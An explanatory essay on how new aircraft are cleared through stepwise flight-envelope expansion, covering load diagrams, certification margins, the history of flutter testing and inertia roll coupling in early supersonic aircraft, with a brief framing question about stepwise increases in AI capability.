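# Flight-test envelope expansion: how new aircraft are cleared step by step, and whether AI capability can be raised the same way

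## What a flight envelope is and how tests enlarge it

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speed, altitude and load within which its builders have shown that it is safe to fly. A new aircraft starts with a small envelope because engineers know it only through calculations, wind-tunnel models and ground tests. They first fly it in the conditions where they trust their predictions most, then take it faster, higher and to heavier loads in planned steps, a process called envelope expansion. At each step they predict what will happen, measure what does, and compare the two before going on. AI developers also raise the capability of their systems in steps. Whether they have an equivalent of that comparison depends on what it involves in aviation, which takes some aerodynamics to explain.

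### Speed, air and lift

True airspeed is how fast an aircraft moves through the air around it. Mach number is that speed divided by the local speed of sound. Aerodynamic forces depend on dynamic pressure, q = ½ρV², where ρ is the air density and V is the true airspeed. Doubling the speed quadruples the dynamic pressure, and thinner air reduces it in proportion.

Engineers combine air density and speed into one number, the equivalent airspeed, which is the speed at sea level that would give the same dynamic pressure. They state it in knots equivalent airspeed (KEAS). At sea level, an aircraft at 300 KEAS has a true airspeed of 300 knots and a Mach number of about 0.45. At about 10,000 feet, using the air density and temperature from a San Diego State University (SDSU) worked example, it flies at 349 knots true and Mach 0.55. At 35,000 feet it flies at about 539 knots true and Mach 0.93. The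 dynamic pressure is the same in all three cases, but at Mach 0.93 some of the air passing over the wing moves faster than sound, and shock waves form there.

Aircraft therefore need two kinds of speed limit, one in equivalent airspeed and one in Mach number. The US rule for airliners, *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* (eCFR), defines design speeds as equivalent airspeeds and allows a Mach number to set the limit at altitude.

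Lift depends on dynamic pressure, wing area and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Raising the nose increases this angle, and lift increases with it up to a critical angle. Past that angle, the flow separates from the wing's upper surface, lift falls, and the wing stalls. A wing can stall at any speed if the pilot pulls the nose up hard enough.

Load factor is lift divided by weight, stated in g. In steady level flight it is 1. Pulling out of a dive takes extra lift to bend the flight path upward. Embry-Riddle's textbook chapter *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts* gives the load factor at the bottom of the curve as n = 1 + V²/(gR), where V is the aircraft's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the radius of the curve. At 200 knots and a radius of about 1,180 feet, the load factor is 4 g. A level turn also takes extra lift, because a banked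 wing directs part of its lift sideways. The load factor in the turn is n = 1/cos φ, where φ is the bank angle, so a 60-degree bank produces 2 g.

### The diagram of load factor against speed

A V–n diagram plots speed on the horizontal axis and load factor on the vertical axis. Pilots mean this diagram when they talk of "opening up the envelope", according to *Stressing Structure*, an article in Kitplanes, a magazine for people who build their own aircraft.

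Stall forms the left-hand edge. The wing can produce only so much lift at a given dynamic pressure, and lift at the stall rises with the square of speed. The stalling speed therefore rises with the square root of the load factor:

V_stall at n g = √n × V_stall at 1 g

An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in level flight stalls at 141 knots in a 60-degree banked turn at 2 g. At 4 g it stalls at 200 knots. On a plot of load factor against speed, these points lie on a curve that rises to the right. The aircraft cannot fly at a given load factor at speeds to the left of the curve.

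Structural strength sets the top edge, a horizontal line at the largest load factor the designers allowed for. This is usually 2.5 g for large airliners, 6 g for fully aerobatic aircraft and 7.5 to 9 g for fighters, according to Embry-Riddle. A similar line at the bottom marks the limit for downward loads, about −1 g for an airliner. The right-hand edge is the design dive speed. Gusts add further lines because a rising gust increases the angle of attack without any action by the pilot. The SDSU example shows the effect of vertical gusts of up to 66 feet per second.

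The stall curve meets the strength line at the corner speed, which pilots also call the manoeuvring speed. If the aircraft in the example has a 4 g structure, its corner speed is 200 knots. Below that speed it stalls before it reaches 4 g, and above it the pilot can overload the wing. The protection below the corner speed covers full, abrupt control inputs under particular design assumptions, and a severe enough gust can still produce high loads. Embry-Riddle is therefore right to be more careful than Code7700, a reference site for pilots, which says the aircraft cannot be overstressed below the corner speed.

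Strictly, each diagram applies to only one weight. A lighter aircraft stalls at a lower speed, so the left-hand edge of its diagram shifts left. A complete envelope is more like a set of diagrams for different weights, altitudes and configurations (such as flaps up or down), and a test team has to choose which combinations to fly.

### Why test pilots go beyond what airlines may do

Limit load is the heaviest load that designers expect the aircraft to meet in service. Ultimate load is limit load times a safety factor, ordinarily 1.5, so an airliner with a 2.5 g limit must have a structure that can withstand 3.75 g. Under the US rules for large aircraft in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.305 Strength and deformation* (2010), the structure must support limit load without harmful permanent deformation. At ultimate load it may bend out of shape but must not break. For small aeroplanes,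 the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 23.303 Factor of safety* (2008) and the section after it require the structure to hold ultimate load for at least three seconds.

Flight tests go no further than limit load. Engineers test for ultimate load on the ground, where they mount a complete airframe in a rig and apply forces that simulate the air loads. Embry-Riddle notes that the builder may not strengthen that airframe specially to pass.

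Speed is different because the test aircraft does exceed the service limit. Airline crews sometimes exceed their intended speed by accident, in turbulence or after an upset, and the aircraft has to survive it. Under one of the two methods the eCFR allows for setting the margin, the manufacturer chooses a design dive speed high enough that the design cruising speed is at most 80% of it. An aircraft with a design cruising speed of 320 KEAS would then need a dive speed of at least 400 KEAS. Dynamic pressure is 56% higher at 400 KEAS than at 320.

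The other way is to calculate the margin. The manufacturer assumes that something upsets the aircraft at its design cruising speed, that it flies for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below the original one, and that the pilot then pulls up at 1.5 g. At 480 knots, the aircraft would descend a little over 2,000 feet in those 20 seconds. The regulation requires the manufacturer to use reliable or conservative aerodynamic data to predict the speed gained. The margin must cover that gain and allow for variations in the atmosphere, instrument errors and differences between individual aircraft. At altitudes where Mach number is the limit, it must be at least 0.07 Mach, or at least 0.05 if the manufacturer can justify that with an analysis that includes the effects of automatic systems.

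Light aircraft follow a simpler rule of thumb. The never-exceed speed marked on the airspeed indicator is 90% of the design dive speed, which Kitplanes, a magazine for home builders, describes as the aircraft's high-speed test limit. According to the magazine Flying, the aircraft should still be free of flutter at the dive speed in smooth air. Flutter is a self-sustaining vibration in which the airflow feeds energy into a flexing structure. *The Envelope, Please*, an article in Kitplanes, explains the practice by saying that builders should test at least beyond where they plan to go with passengers.

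### From prediction to the next test point

Testers follow the build-up approach, moving from the best understood and least hazardous conditions to the least understood and most hazardous. Along the way they repeat a cycle that engineers often call predict, test, validate.

Engineers first predict the forces on the aircraft from wind-tunnel measurements and computer calculations, and use a model of the structure to predict how it will bend and vibrate. In ground tests, technicians then fix strain gauges, small sensors that register stretching, to the wing and apply known loads. Engineers need this calibration to convert strain readings in flight into loads, which they can compare with the predictions.

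The next step is simulation. At NASA, pilots had to fly every test point in a simulator before flying it in the aircraft, according to IO-Aero's *Flight Test* (2023), whose writer worked at NASA. A test point is one planned combination of speed, altitude, configuration and manoeuvre. In the simulator, the pilot can practise reaching that condition and rehearse failures at no risk.

*Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, by Hashii and Thompson, draws on their work at the US Air Force Test Center and NASA's Armstrong centre to describe a second use for the simulator. Most predictions assume a perfectly flown manoeuvre, but a simulator session shows engineers how the pilot will actually fly it. However, flight-test simulations have traditionally left out realistic structural responses, so a good rehearsal is not evidence that the wing will respond as expected.

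First flight takes place well inside the predicted envelope, above the stall speed and far below the dive speed. Hashii and Thompson write that it is arguably the riskiest flight for the electrical, hydraulic and flight-control systems but generally the least risky for the structure, because analysis has shown so much margin that engineers usually need not monitor loads. Structural risk grows as later tests move towards high speed, high load factor and low altitude, where margins shrink and the manoeuvres are harder to fly.

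They also surveyed 26 serious test accidents since 1960, each of which killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed the aircraft or cost at least $2 million. None of the accidents involving a structural failure happened in the first 40 flights. The sample is small, and these are counts by flight number, not rates per flight, but the pattern is what one would expect if the build-up approach puts the structural hazard last. It also helps explain the paper's complaint that organisations train the first-flight team most rigorously, while engineers who join later, for flights at the edges of the envelope, often get a couple of mentored flights and a slide briefing.

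During a test point, the aircraft radios its measurements, called telemetry, to a control room. Engineers use them to check that the aircraft stays within its limits and to plan the next point while the aircraft is still flying. *Test Plan Author's Guide* (Carlson, Liebmann and colleagues, 2022), a handbook for the Air Force's test wing at Edwards, separates measurements needed for safety of flight from those needed only for data. The aircraft returns to base if a safety measurement fails, but if a data-only measurement fails and affects one planned point, the crew may carry on with other work.

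Testers then compare the outcomes with what they expected. In a briefing on its test pilot school, NAVAIR (2020), the US Navy's air systems command, says a tester's tasks include analysing the differences, deciding which are significant, and helping decision-makers judge the risk of proceeding. This takes judgement, although some programmes, such as NASA's X-59, also set a numerical continuation criterion, the largest difference at which the test may go on. A hazard analysis written beforehand sets out what the crew will do if something goes wrong.

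When a programme flies several times a week, analysis tends to fall behind the flying. Hashii and Thompson recommend fixed break points at which the analysis must be finished before testing continues. One place they suggest to "stop and consider" is between 80% and 100% of design limit load, which for an aircraft with a 4 g design limit means a halt at roughly 3.2 g.

### Development and certification

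Most envelope expansion is development testing, in which the builder wants to learn how the aircraft behaves and expects to change it. In certification testing, which comes later, the manufacturer shows a regulator (the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States) that the finished design meets each rule. Normally the company's own pilots have already flown the conditions being tested. Armed forces also distinguish developmental testing, which checks the aircraft against its specification, from operational testing, which is done by the people who will use it.

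Neither kind covers every condition. Hashii and Thompson note that final structural clearances usually come from correlating flight results with structural analysis. Engineers use the test points to check the model, then use the model to clear the much larger number of conditions that nobody flew. The Code of Federal Regulations similarly requires manufacturers to validate their load-prediction methods by measuring loads in flight, unless they can show that the methods are already reliable. That exception is reasonable for a conventional wing, but it means that a certified load may depend on evidence from an earlier aircraft.

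Test results apply to the aircraft as it was flown, so they may no longer hold after a design change. Carlson and colleagues tell test teams to consider which existing functions a new feature might disturb and to retest the critical ones, a practice they call regression testing. How much to repeat depends on a judgement about which parts interact, and that judgement can be wrong.

### Why the prediction has to come first

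Suppose the model of the 4 g aircraft predicts a bending load at the wing root that rises in proportion to load factor, reaching 100 units at 4 g. At 2 g the load should be 50, but in flight the gauges show 58. That is far below what the wing can carry, so a team with no written prediction would record a successful flight and move on. Comparing the measurement with the prediction shows that the load is 16% higher than expected, and that 4 g would probably produce 116 units, which is above the limit load and may bend the wing permanently.

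The prediction also has to be made before the flight, because an engineer can nearly always adjust a model's quantities afterward to reproduce the measured 58. Adjusting the model is legitimate and routine, but the adjusted model is untested until it gives a figure for 3 g and the aircraft then flies 3 g. The prediction doesn't have to come from theory. An engineer can draw a line through the last few measurements and extend it to the next point, provided they do so before the flight.

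The evidence that a good match at one test point provides about the next depends on the physics in between. Wing bending grows fairly steadily with load factor, so measurements at 2 g are a decent guide to 3 g. But flutter can be absent at one speed and destroy the aircraft at a slightly higher one, and a team that measures only loads may get no warning.

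## 1916 to 1945: flutter and the first tests that approached a limit in steps

A wing struck on the ground vibrates at a few particular frequencies, like a ruler held over the edge of a desk. At each frequency it moves in a different shape, which engineers call a mode. In one mode the wing bends and its tip moves up and down. In another it twists, so the leading edge rises while the trailing edge falls. The vibrations die away because friction in the structure uses up their energy, and the rate at which they do so is called the damping.

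In flight, the air usually adds damping. A wing moving upward meets the air at a smaller angle of attack and loses lift, while a wing moving downward gains lift, so the change in lift opposes the motion. But twisting the wing also changes its angle of attack, which allows the air to drive a vibration.

### How the airflow feeds energy in

Suppose the wing bends and twists at the same frequency. If the nose-up twist peaks when the wing is at the top of its stroke, the extra lift helps the wing on the way up and hinders it equally on the way down. If the twist peaks a quarter of a cycle earlier, when the wing is rising fastest, the extra lift pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving throughout the cycle. A simplified calculation gives the energy for one cycle:

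energy gained = π q S a h θ sin φ

energy lost = π q S a h (ωh/V)

Here q is dynamic pressure, S is the wing area, a is the rate at which lift grows with angle of attack, and V is the airspeed. The bending and twisting amplitudes are h and θ, φ is the angle by which the twist leads the bending, and ω is the frequency in radians per second. Because q grows with the square of speed, the energy gained grows with V², but the energy lost grows only with V. At some speed the gain equals the loss, the damping is zero, and the vibration continues without dying away.

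Above that speed every cycle adds energy. If the amplitude grows by 10% per cycle at 10 cycles a second, it is about 17 times larger after three seconds, which leaves a pilot little time to slow down.

A real wing is more complicated because the phase angle changes with speed and the lift responds with a delay. The two modes also start at different frequencies, and the airflow shifts them until both settle on a common one. The German engineer von Schlippe (1936), in *The Question of Spontaneous Wing Oscillations*, reported a small model wing that bent at 8.5 cycles a second, twisted at 13.3 and fluttered at 10.7.

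### Tails, hinges and balance weights

The first recorded flutter incident happened in 1916 on the Handley Page O/400, a twin-engined British biplane bomber, according to the NASA paper *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995). Its two elevators, the hinged tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down, had separate controls. When the rear fuselage twisted, one elevator could swing up as the other swung down, and the unequal lift could twist the fuselage further. Engineers fixed the problem by joining the elevators with a stiff torque tube, which made them move together.

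Builders still use strong elevator connections, but Kitplanes' *Wind Tunnel* explains that they cannot do so on a V-shaped tail, where the two surfaces must move independently to control both pitch and yaw. The main defence against flutter there is mass balancing, which engineers developed in response to another kind of flutter, between wings and ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft), that became common during the First World War.

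Most of a control surface's structure lies behind its hinge, which makes it tail-heavy. According to *Hands, Mind, and Heart*, an article from EAA, an American association of amateur aircraft builders, this condition is generally considered the major cause of control-surface flutter. When the wing accelerates upward, the aileron's heavy trailing edge lags and droops. This increases lift, which can push the wing further up. A weight ahead of the hinge moves the surface's centre of gravity forward, so the wing's motion no longer swings it.

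Kehoe credits von Baumhauer and Koning with the idea of adding balance weight to control surfaces to prevent flutter. Frazer wrote in *Aeroplane Wing Flutter* (1929) that he believed their 1923 congress paper began the theory of wing oscillations. Mild cases of flutter still occurred, and engineers usually stopped them by adding more balance weight. The balance is easy to upset, and Kitplanes reports that some V-tailed Beechcraft Bonanzas fluttered after painters applied thick, heavy coats to the tail surfaces.

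### Flying to maximum speed and watching

After the war, designers moved from wings braced with external wires to cantilevered wings, which carry their loads internally. Speeds also rose, and flutter of the wings themselves began to appear around 1925. Air racers often encountered it. *Experimental Aeroelasticity* (Ricketts, 1990) describes a 1934 racer whose pilot cut sections off the wing tips until the flutter stopped.

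No formal flutter test existed at this time. Pilots flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed and watched whether the structure stayed stable. An uneventful flight proved little, because a vibration may not appear until something sets it off.

Engineers could test an aircraft on the ground by hanging it on elastic supports, shaking it with a rotating off-centre weight, and noting the frequencies at which it responded most strongly. To estimate the flutter speed, they multiplied the wing's chord (its width from front to back) by the vibration frequency and divided by an empirical factor. Von Schlippe gave a range of 0.89 to 1.15 for this factor on wings, so the choice of factor alone could change the answer by 29%. Engineers often didn't know the flutter frequency, so they used one measured on the ground instead.

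The regulations allowed for these errors by limiting an aircraft to 75% of the estimated flutter speed. Many fast aircraft could not meet that limit, so the designs that looked most doubtful after the ground test had to pass the most dangerous flight test. Their builders had to show freedom from flutter by flying them at 1.5 times the level speed, where dynamic pressure is 2.25 times as high. Von Schlippe added that crews had to cover the whole speed range rather than reach the top speed once. They had to do this at different engine speeds and, if possible, in gusty weather.

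### Von Schlippe's method

The method that the Junkers aircraft company developed, and that von Schlippe described in February 1935, resembles a way of testing columns. A straight column under a growing load barely bends until it buckles. If an engineer applies the load slightly off-centre, the column bends a little from the start, and bends faster as the load approaches the buckling load. The engineer can plot the deflection against the load and, without breaking the column, estimate the load at which the deflection would become infinite. Von Schlippe believed that estimate could be accurate to within a few percent.

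For an aircraft, a shaker, which is an unbalanced weight driven by a motor, replaces the off-centre load. Engineers first do the ground vibration test, now only to find the natural frequencies and mode shapes. They then install the shaker and a recorder. The crew flies at a safe speed and runs the shaker through its whole frequency range while the recorder registers the amplitude. The amplitude peaks at each resonance, where the shaking frequency matches one of the aircraft's natural frequencies. The crew repeats the sweep at a higher speed. The engineers then plot the largest peak at each speed and estimate the speed at which the curve would rise without limit.

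This works because the amplitude at resonance is roughly proportional to the shaking force divided by the damping, so halving the damping roughly doubles the amplitude. Suppose the peaks are 2 mm at 200 km/h and 3 mm at 300 km/h, and the damping is falling steadily with speed. The reciprocals of the two amplitudes, 1/2 and 1/3, lie on a line that reaches zero at 500 km/h, which is the estimated flutter speed. The same line gives 6 mm at 400 km/h and 12 mm at 450 km/h, so much of the increase that warns of flutter comes close to the flutter speed. The estimate also depends on the damping continuing to fall at the same rate.

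In von Schlippe's calculations, the amplitude first fell as speed increased, because the air added damping, then reached a minimum and rose. A team that stopped testing while the amplitude was still falling would have no evidence of the speed at which flutter would start.

He checked the method in a wind tunnel on the model wing, which was 60 cm long with a 12 cm chord. The measured points barely scattered, and the estimated flutter speed of 24 metres per second proved correct. In these tests the shaker pushed on the front of the wing. When he moved it to the trailing edge, the vibration became jerky and the method failed. He explained that a force near the leading edge makes the twist lead the bending, as it does in flutter, whereas a force at the trailing edge makes the bending lead the twist, which damps the vibration.

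Von Schlippe thought the method needed more calculation and wind-tunnel work before anyone tried it in flight, but "certain circumstances", which he did not specify, forced a quick flight test. The concern was the rudders of the twin-engined Junkers Ju 86. Engineers put the unbalanced weight in the tail fairing and ran a thin wire from the rudder to a recorder at the observer's seat.

Without balance weights on the rudders, the curve indicated a flutter speed that a crew had already encountered by accident on an earlier flight. This is good evidence for the method, but weaker than a correct forecast would have been, because the engineers already knew the speed when they drew the curve. With the weights fitted, the crew flew at up to 400 km/h. The amplitude rose in places but did not tend to rise continuously, and von Schlippe concluded that the balanced rudders were no longer prone to flutter.

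### The Ju 90 and the AT-8

German engineers used the technique successfully on several aircraft until February 1938, when the first Junkers Ju 90, a four-engined airliner, broke up in the air. It was making over-speed tests from Dessau, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Junkers Ju-90V1 D-AALU, Monday 7 February 1938*. The pilot, Karlheinz Kindermann, and an engineer, Erich Gast, escaped by parachute, but a second engineer, Hahnemann, died. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives dates the crash a day earlier but lists the same survivors. A United Press Association telegram from the time, *Crash During Test*, placed the crash at Nuremberg and reported that the pilot had died, probably in error.

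The word "flutter" appears in neither accident record. That diagnosis comes from Kehoe, who relies on a 1958 history of flutter testing and gives two probable causes: inadequate equipment for shaking the structure and unsatisfactory equipment for measuring and recording its response. Either could mislead a crew that was following the method correctly. If the shaker barely excites the dangerous mode, or the recorder misses the peak in its response, the curve looks flat even when the structure is close to flutter.

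Von Schlippe had warned of these problems three years before the crash. He wrote that a test could succeed or fail depending on where the shaker was placed, that the shaker needed enough force to overcome internal friction and give accurate readings, and that the operator should be able to see the amplitude continuously. Kehoe reports that German engineers in the 1930s also traced some unexpected flutter to badly placed shakers.

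American engineers tried the method in the 1940s. On the Martin XPBM-1 flying boat, they had difficulty controlling the shaker's frequency and could not keep it tuned to the resonance. When the shaker is off resonance, the measured amplitude is below the true peak, so the aircraft looks safer than it is. This error grows near flutter because a resonance narrows as its damping falls.

In November 1941, testers at Wright Field in Ohio flew the Cessna AT-8, a twin-engined trainer, and plotted the response of each wing as a multiple of its amplitude at 100 mph. Kehoe judges from the plot that the aircraft avoided destructive flutter "by the narrowest of margins". The test showed that the method could produce a warning, but only when the crew flew very near the flutter speed. Kehoe considered this still true in 1995, and still one of the main reasons that flutter testing was hazardous.

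### Why the shaking has to be strong

In the simple theory, even the smallest disturbance grows when an aircraft flies above its flutter speed. In real control systems, friction in the hinges and cables can keep a small vibration from growing until a larger disturbance overcomes the friction. An aircraft can therefore fly faster than its flutter speed without fluttering.

*Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques*, a 1958 paper by Stringham and Lenk, describes an aircraft that fluttered at a lower speed than it had already flown. The incident led testers to jolt the structure routinely as they worked up in speed, by moving the controls sharply and firing small explosive charges. Kehoe cites another case from the paper, in which a tail fin showed no flutter when pilots tested it with sharp rudder movements, but fluttered at a speed 5 knots lower when small rocket charges jolted it harder.

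The same problem occurred in 1986 with the Transavia PL12/T-400, an Australian agricultural aircraft. Its testers relied on control movements and natural turbulence to shake it, and saw no flutter. On a later flight in rough weather, the rudder and tail boom oscillated violently, because the weather shook the aircraft harder than the test had.

Errors from weak excitation are sometimes on the safe side. When testers on NASA's F-16XL compared natural turbulence with a device on the wing that produced regular pulses of lift, damping estimates from turbulence were consistently lower, an error that could halt testing of a safe aircraft. But turbulence excited only one mode well, at 8 cycles a second, while the device excited all of them, and damping can't be measured in a mode that isn't excited. On the B-58 bomber in the 1950s, engineers found they needed at least three to four times the excitation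 that turbulence provided.

Stronger shakers have drawbacks. The force from a rotating weight grows with the square of its rotation speed, so a weight that is adequate at high frequency may produce little force at low frequency. For the XB-36 bomber, engineers designed a shaker that produced 1,000 pounds of force, but it would have added 400 to 500 pounds to each wing. That much added mass can change the vibrations being measured, and the engineers never installed the shaker. Structural fatigue also limits how hard testers can shake an aircraft.

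Flutter tests of small aircraft still rely on the pilot to set off vibrations. Akaflieg Stuttgart's *Flutter Tests on the fs33* (2019) describes how students fitted new winglets to their glider and then had to test it to 310 km/h, above its permitted maximum of 280. The pilot held a chosen speed and either moved a control surface back and forth at a set frequency or struck the stick. Kehoe notes that pilots usually cannot set off vibrations above about 10 cycles a second by hand.

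### What the 1935 method had and what it lacked

Von Schlippe's procedure already included planned steps in speed, a measurement at each step, and an extrapolation to speeds nobody had flown. Kehoe finds the same components in modern flutter testing, where engineers still shake the structure, measure the response and analyse it for stability.

The Junkers engineers had no independent prediction to compare with each measurement. Von Schlippe thought a full calculation practically impossible because an aircraft could vibrate in too many ways. Theodorsen developed his flutter theory in the United States in the same year, but the Junkers engineers forecast the result at the next speed only from the curve through their previous measurements. Today, engineers measure a prototype's vibrations on the ground and compare them with simulation models before the flutter test in flight, according to Germany's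 aerospace research centre, DLR (2025).

Von Schlippe also gave no rule for when to stop, such as a maximum amplitude, so someone in the aircraft had to decide from a steepening curve whether to continue. In the 1940s, engineers often recorded the vibrations on photographic paper, which they had to develop before they could read it. Telemetry did not commonly allow them to follow the test from the ground until the 1950s.

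Even a well-measured curve reflects only the physics at the speeds already flown. In 1944, pilots from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor, were testing the new P-80 jet fighter when they encountered aileron buzz, a rapid vibration of the control surface linked to moving shock waves on the wing. Extrapolating from speeds too low for shock waves to form could not have predicted it.

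## 1946 to 1956: research aircraft beyond Mach 1 and inertia roll coupling

The shock waves that made the P-80's ailerons buzz also changed how aircraft responded to their controls. Engineers could not study this in the wind tunnels of the 1940s, because shock waves spread across the tunnel as the air neared Mach 1, and more power did not raise the speed further. So the US armed forces and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) turned to research aircraft that could fly at those speeds and record what happened.

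### Small steps to Mach 1

A bomber carried the rocket-powered Bell XS-1, later called the X-1, to high altitude and released it. According to NASA, the aircraft's planners first wanted data at high subsonic speeds, and meant to go closer to Mach 1 only if flight tests showed this was feasible.

Drake, McLaughlin and Goodman, in *Results Obtained During Accelerated Transonic Tests of the Bell XS-1 Airplane*, described flights up to Mach 0.92 at about 30,000 feet. On most aircraft of the time the stabiliser, the part of the horizontal tail ahead of the elevator, hardly moved in flight, but a motor on the X-1 could tilt the whole stabiliser.

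The engineers compared how much elevator the pilot, Chuck Yeager, needed to hold the aircraft steady at two stabiliser settings. If cancelling a given change in the stabiliser takes 4 degrees of elevator instead of 2, the elevator is half as effective. By this measure, it lost about half its effect between Mach 0.70 and Mach 0.87. At one setting, Yeager did not want to go past Mach 0.88 because the stick was well forward and the forces on it were large. With the stabiliser at 2.2 degrees, he reached Mach 0.92.

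Near Mach 0.94 the elevator had almost no effect, and the team stopped flying to work out why. A shock wave on the tail was preventing the elevator from changing the pressure on the surface ahead of it. Yeager instead controlled pitch by tilting the whole stabiliser, which still worked. He passed Mach 1 on 14 October 1947, according to *The Second Generation X-1s*, an article on the engineering history site ETHW.

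Small steps worked well here because the elevator weakened over a wide range of speeds, the engineers measured the loss on the way, and the aircraft had a second control that still worked. The team also wanted to get through the range quickly. Drake and colleagues wrote that the pilot made only mild manoeuvres and that they studied in detail only what they needed for safety. The flights therefore gave little evidence about fast rolls.

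### What a fast roll does to a long fuselage

William Phillips, an engineer at NACA's Langley laboratory, came across the problem by accident in 1947. His memoir, *Journey in Aeronautical Research*, published by NASA, describes how an aircraft dropped a 1,350-pound model of the XS-1 from about 30,000 feet to test whether the elevator would work near Mach 1. Phillips saw that the model's wing was slightly twisted, enough to roll it at about 250 degrees a second. He added small wedges to cancel the twist, but the model rolled anyway. At about Mach 0.75 it pitched violently between a positive and a negative stall.

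Phillips (1948) published the explanation in *Effect of Steady Rolling on Longitudinal and Directional Stability*. A long fuselage behaves like two heavy weights joined by a rod, one at the nose and one at the tail. If the rod points slightly away from the axis it is spinning about, the weights swing outwards and the angle grows. On an aircraft, the tail surfaces push the fuselage back into line with the oncoming air. The outward force grows with the square of the roll rate but the push from the tail does not, so at some roll rate the tail can no longer hold the fuselage in line.

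Suppose the aircraft rolls steadily about its direction of flight at p radians per second, with its nose at a small angle of attack α. The swing produces a pitching moment of (Iz − Ix)p²α. The air produces a moment of Mα·α, where Mα is negative because it brings the nose back. The two cancel when

p² = −Mα/(Iz − Ix)

The same balance for a small sideslip β, the sideways angle between the nose and the oncoming air, gives

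p² = Nβ/(Iy − Ix)

Ix, Iy and Iz are the moments of inertia in roll, pitch and yaw, which measure how strongly the aircraft's mass resists being turned about each axis. Mα is the pitching moment per radian of angle of attack, and Nβ is the yawing moment per radian of sideslip. A positive Nβ turns the nose into the oncoming air, a tendency called directional stability. Phillips wrote his result in terms of the natural frequencies of pitch and yaw and assumed that all the mass lay in a flat sheet. The two formulas follow from the more general derivation in *Coupling Dynamics in Aircraft* (1997) by Richard Day, a NACA engineer who worked on several of the aircraft in this section.

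Mass in the wings swings outwards too, and in yaw it opposes the swing of the fuselage, which raises the roll rate at which yaw becomes unstable. Jet and rocket aircraft had short, thin wings and carried most of their weight in the fuselage, so they lost much of this protection.

Take a fighter with these invented figures:

- Ix = 15,000, Iy = 80,000 and Iz = 95,000 kg·m²
- Mα = −720,000 and Nβ = 260,000 newton-metres per radian

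For pitch, p² = 720,000/80,000 = 9, so the critical roll rate is 3 radians per second, or 172 degrees per second. For yaw, p² = 260,000/65,000 = 4, so the critical roll rate is 2 radians per second, or 115 degrees per second. The aircraft diverges at any roll rate between the two. Above 3 radians per second it becomes stable again, much as a shaft whirls at its critical speed and runs smoothly when it turns faster, but a pilot would have to pass through the unstable range to get there.

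At a roll rate of 2.5 radians per second, with no damping, Phillips's equations give a divergence that doubles about every 1.6 seconds. It grows by about 30% in a quarter roll, which takes 0.6 seconds, and roughly triples in a full roll. Phillips thought that the unstable cases he had studied would not generally cause very large changes in attitude in rolls of up to 90 degrees, but might in a 360-degree roll.

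Altitude makes the problem worse. A given aileron deflection at a given true airspeed produces roughly the same roll rate at any height, but the restoring moments weaken as dynamic pressure falls with altitude. If dynamic pressure halves, the critical yaw rate in the example falls from 2 to 1.4 radians per second. Phillips calculated that one existing transonic research aircraft, rolling at Mach 0.8, would become unstable above about 28,000 feet or 46,000 feet, depending on its centre of gravity position.

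He advised designers to make pitch and yaw stability about equal, which closes the gap between the two critical rates. He also recommended making both fairly large, because pitch stability changes as the centre of gravity moves.

### Directional stability above Mach 1

Directional stability tends to fall above Mach 1. The tail fin turns the nose into the oncoming air, while the forward fuselage tends to turn it away. In supersonic flow, the lift that a thin surface such as the fin produces per degree of angle falls roughly in proportion to 1/√(M² − 1), where M is the Mach number, but the effect of the fuselage changes much less.

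Suppose that at Mach 1.5 the fin contributes 100 units of stability and the fuselage takes away 40, which leaves 60. At Mach 2 the fin contributes about 65, which leaves 25, and at Mach 3 it contributes about 40, which leaves nothing. These figures are invented, and a real fin usually weakens less steeply, but the total falls much faster than the fin's contribution. Making the fin only 20% more effective at Mach 2 would raise the total from 25 to 38, a gain of about half.

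### The X-1A, December 1953

The Air Force ordered the X-1A in April 1948 as a faster version of the X-1 and wanted it to reach Mach 2.5. Yeager first flew it under power on 21 November 1953. *Wild Ride in the Bell X-1A*, an article on Yeager's website, says that he and his flight-test engineer, Jack Ridley, wanted to outdo NACA and the Navy before the 17 December anniversary of the Wright brothers' first flight.

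Yeager reached Mach 1.15 on the first flight, Mach 1.5 on 2 December and Mach 1.9 on 8 December. The article mentions heavy stick forces but otherwise describes the flights as smooth. Bell's engineers then warned him to fly with extreme caution. On the next flight he reached Mach 2.44, according to a NASA fact sheet, and lost control. The aircraft tumbled a long way before he regained control and landed.

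The increases in Mach number were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.54, growing as the aircraft moved into less familiar conditions. NASA attributes the loss of control to a fall in directional stability that allowed inertia coupling to occur. On two flights in 1954, Major Arthur Murray met a similar but milder instability at lower speed and higher altitude, so three X-1A flights had by then shown the danger.

### The F-100A and the X-3, October 1954

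In October 1954 George Welch, chief test pilot of North American Aviation, died in an F-100A, one of the company's new supersonic fighters. Day attributes the accident to inertia roll coupling. That month NACA's Joe Walker had the same problem in the Douglas X-3, a research aircraft with a long, thin fuselage and very short wings.

Walker made both rolls on one flight, NACA's tenth in the X-3. He made the first at Mach 0.92 and 30,000 feet, moving the ailerons abruptly while holding the rudder fixed. The angles of attack and sideslip swung widely, but the forces on the aircraft were not excessive, so Walker went on to the next test point and repeated the roll at Mach 1.05.

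The Mach number rose by only 0.13, but at the same height that raises dynamic pressure by 30%. This time the sideslip reached 20 degrees and the nose pitched down to an angle of attack of −13 degrees. Walker pulled back and overshot to +19 degrees. Loads peaked at about 7 g vertically and 2 g sideways, which was the design limit for sideways load. He put the controls in neutral and the motion died away. The first roll had already shown the divergence, but Walker judged it by the loads, which were low partly because the dynamic pressure was low.

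NACA pilot Scott Crossfield then deliberately tested the F-100A between October and December, flying it with its original fin and with two larger ones. In one roll with the original fin, at Mach 0.7 and 32,000 feet, sideslip reached 26 degrees and the downward load reached 4.4 g, 50% over the design limit. The aircraft could reach Mach 1.48 in a dive, more than twice the Mach number of this roll. Clearing it to a high Mach number had therefore not established that fast rolls were safe at a lower one.

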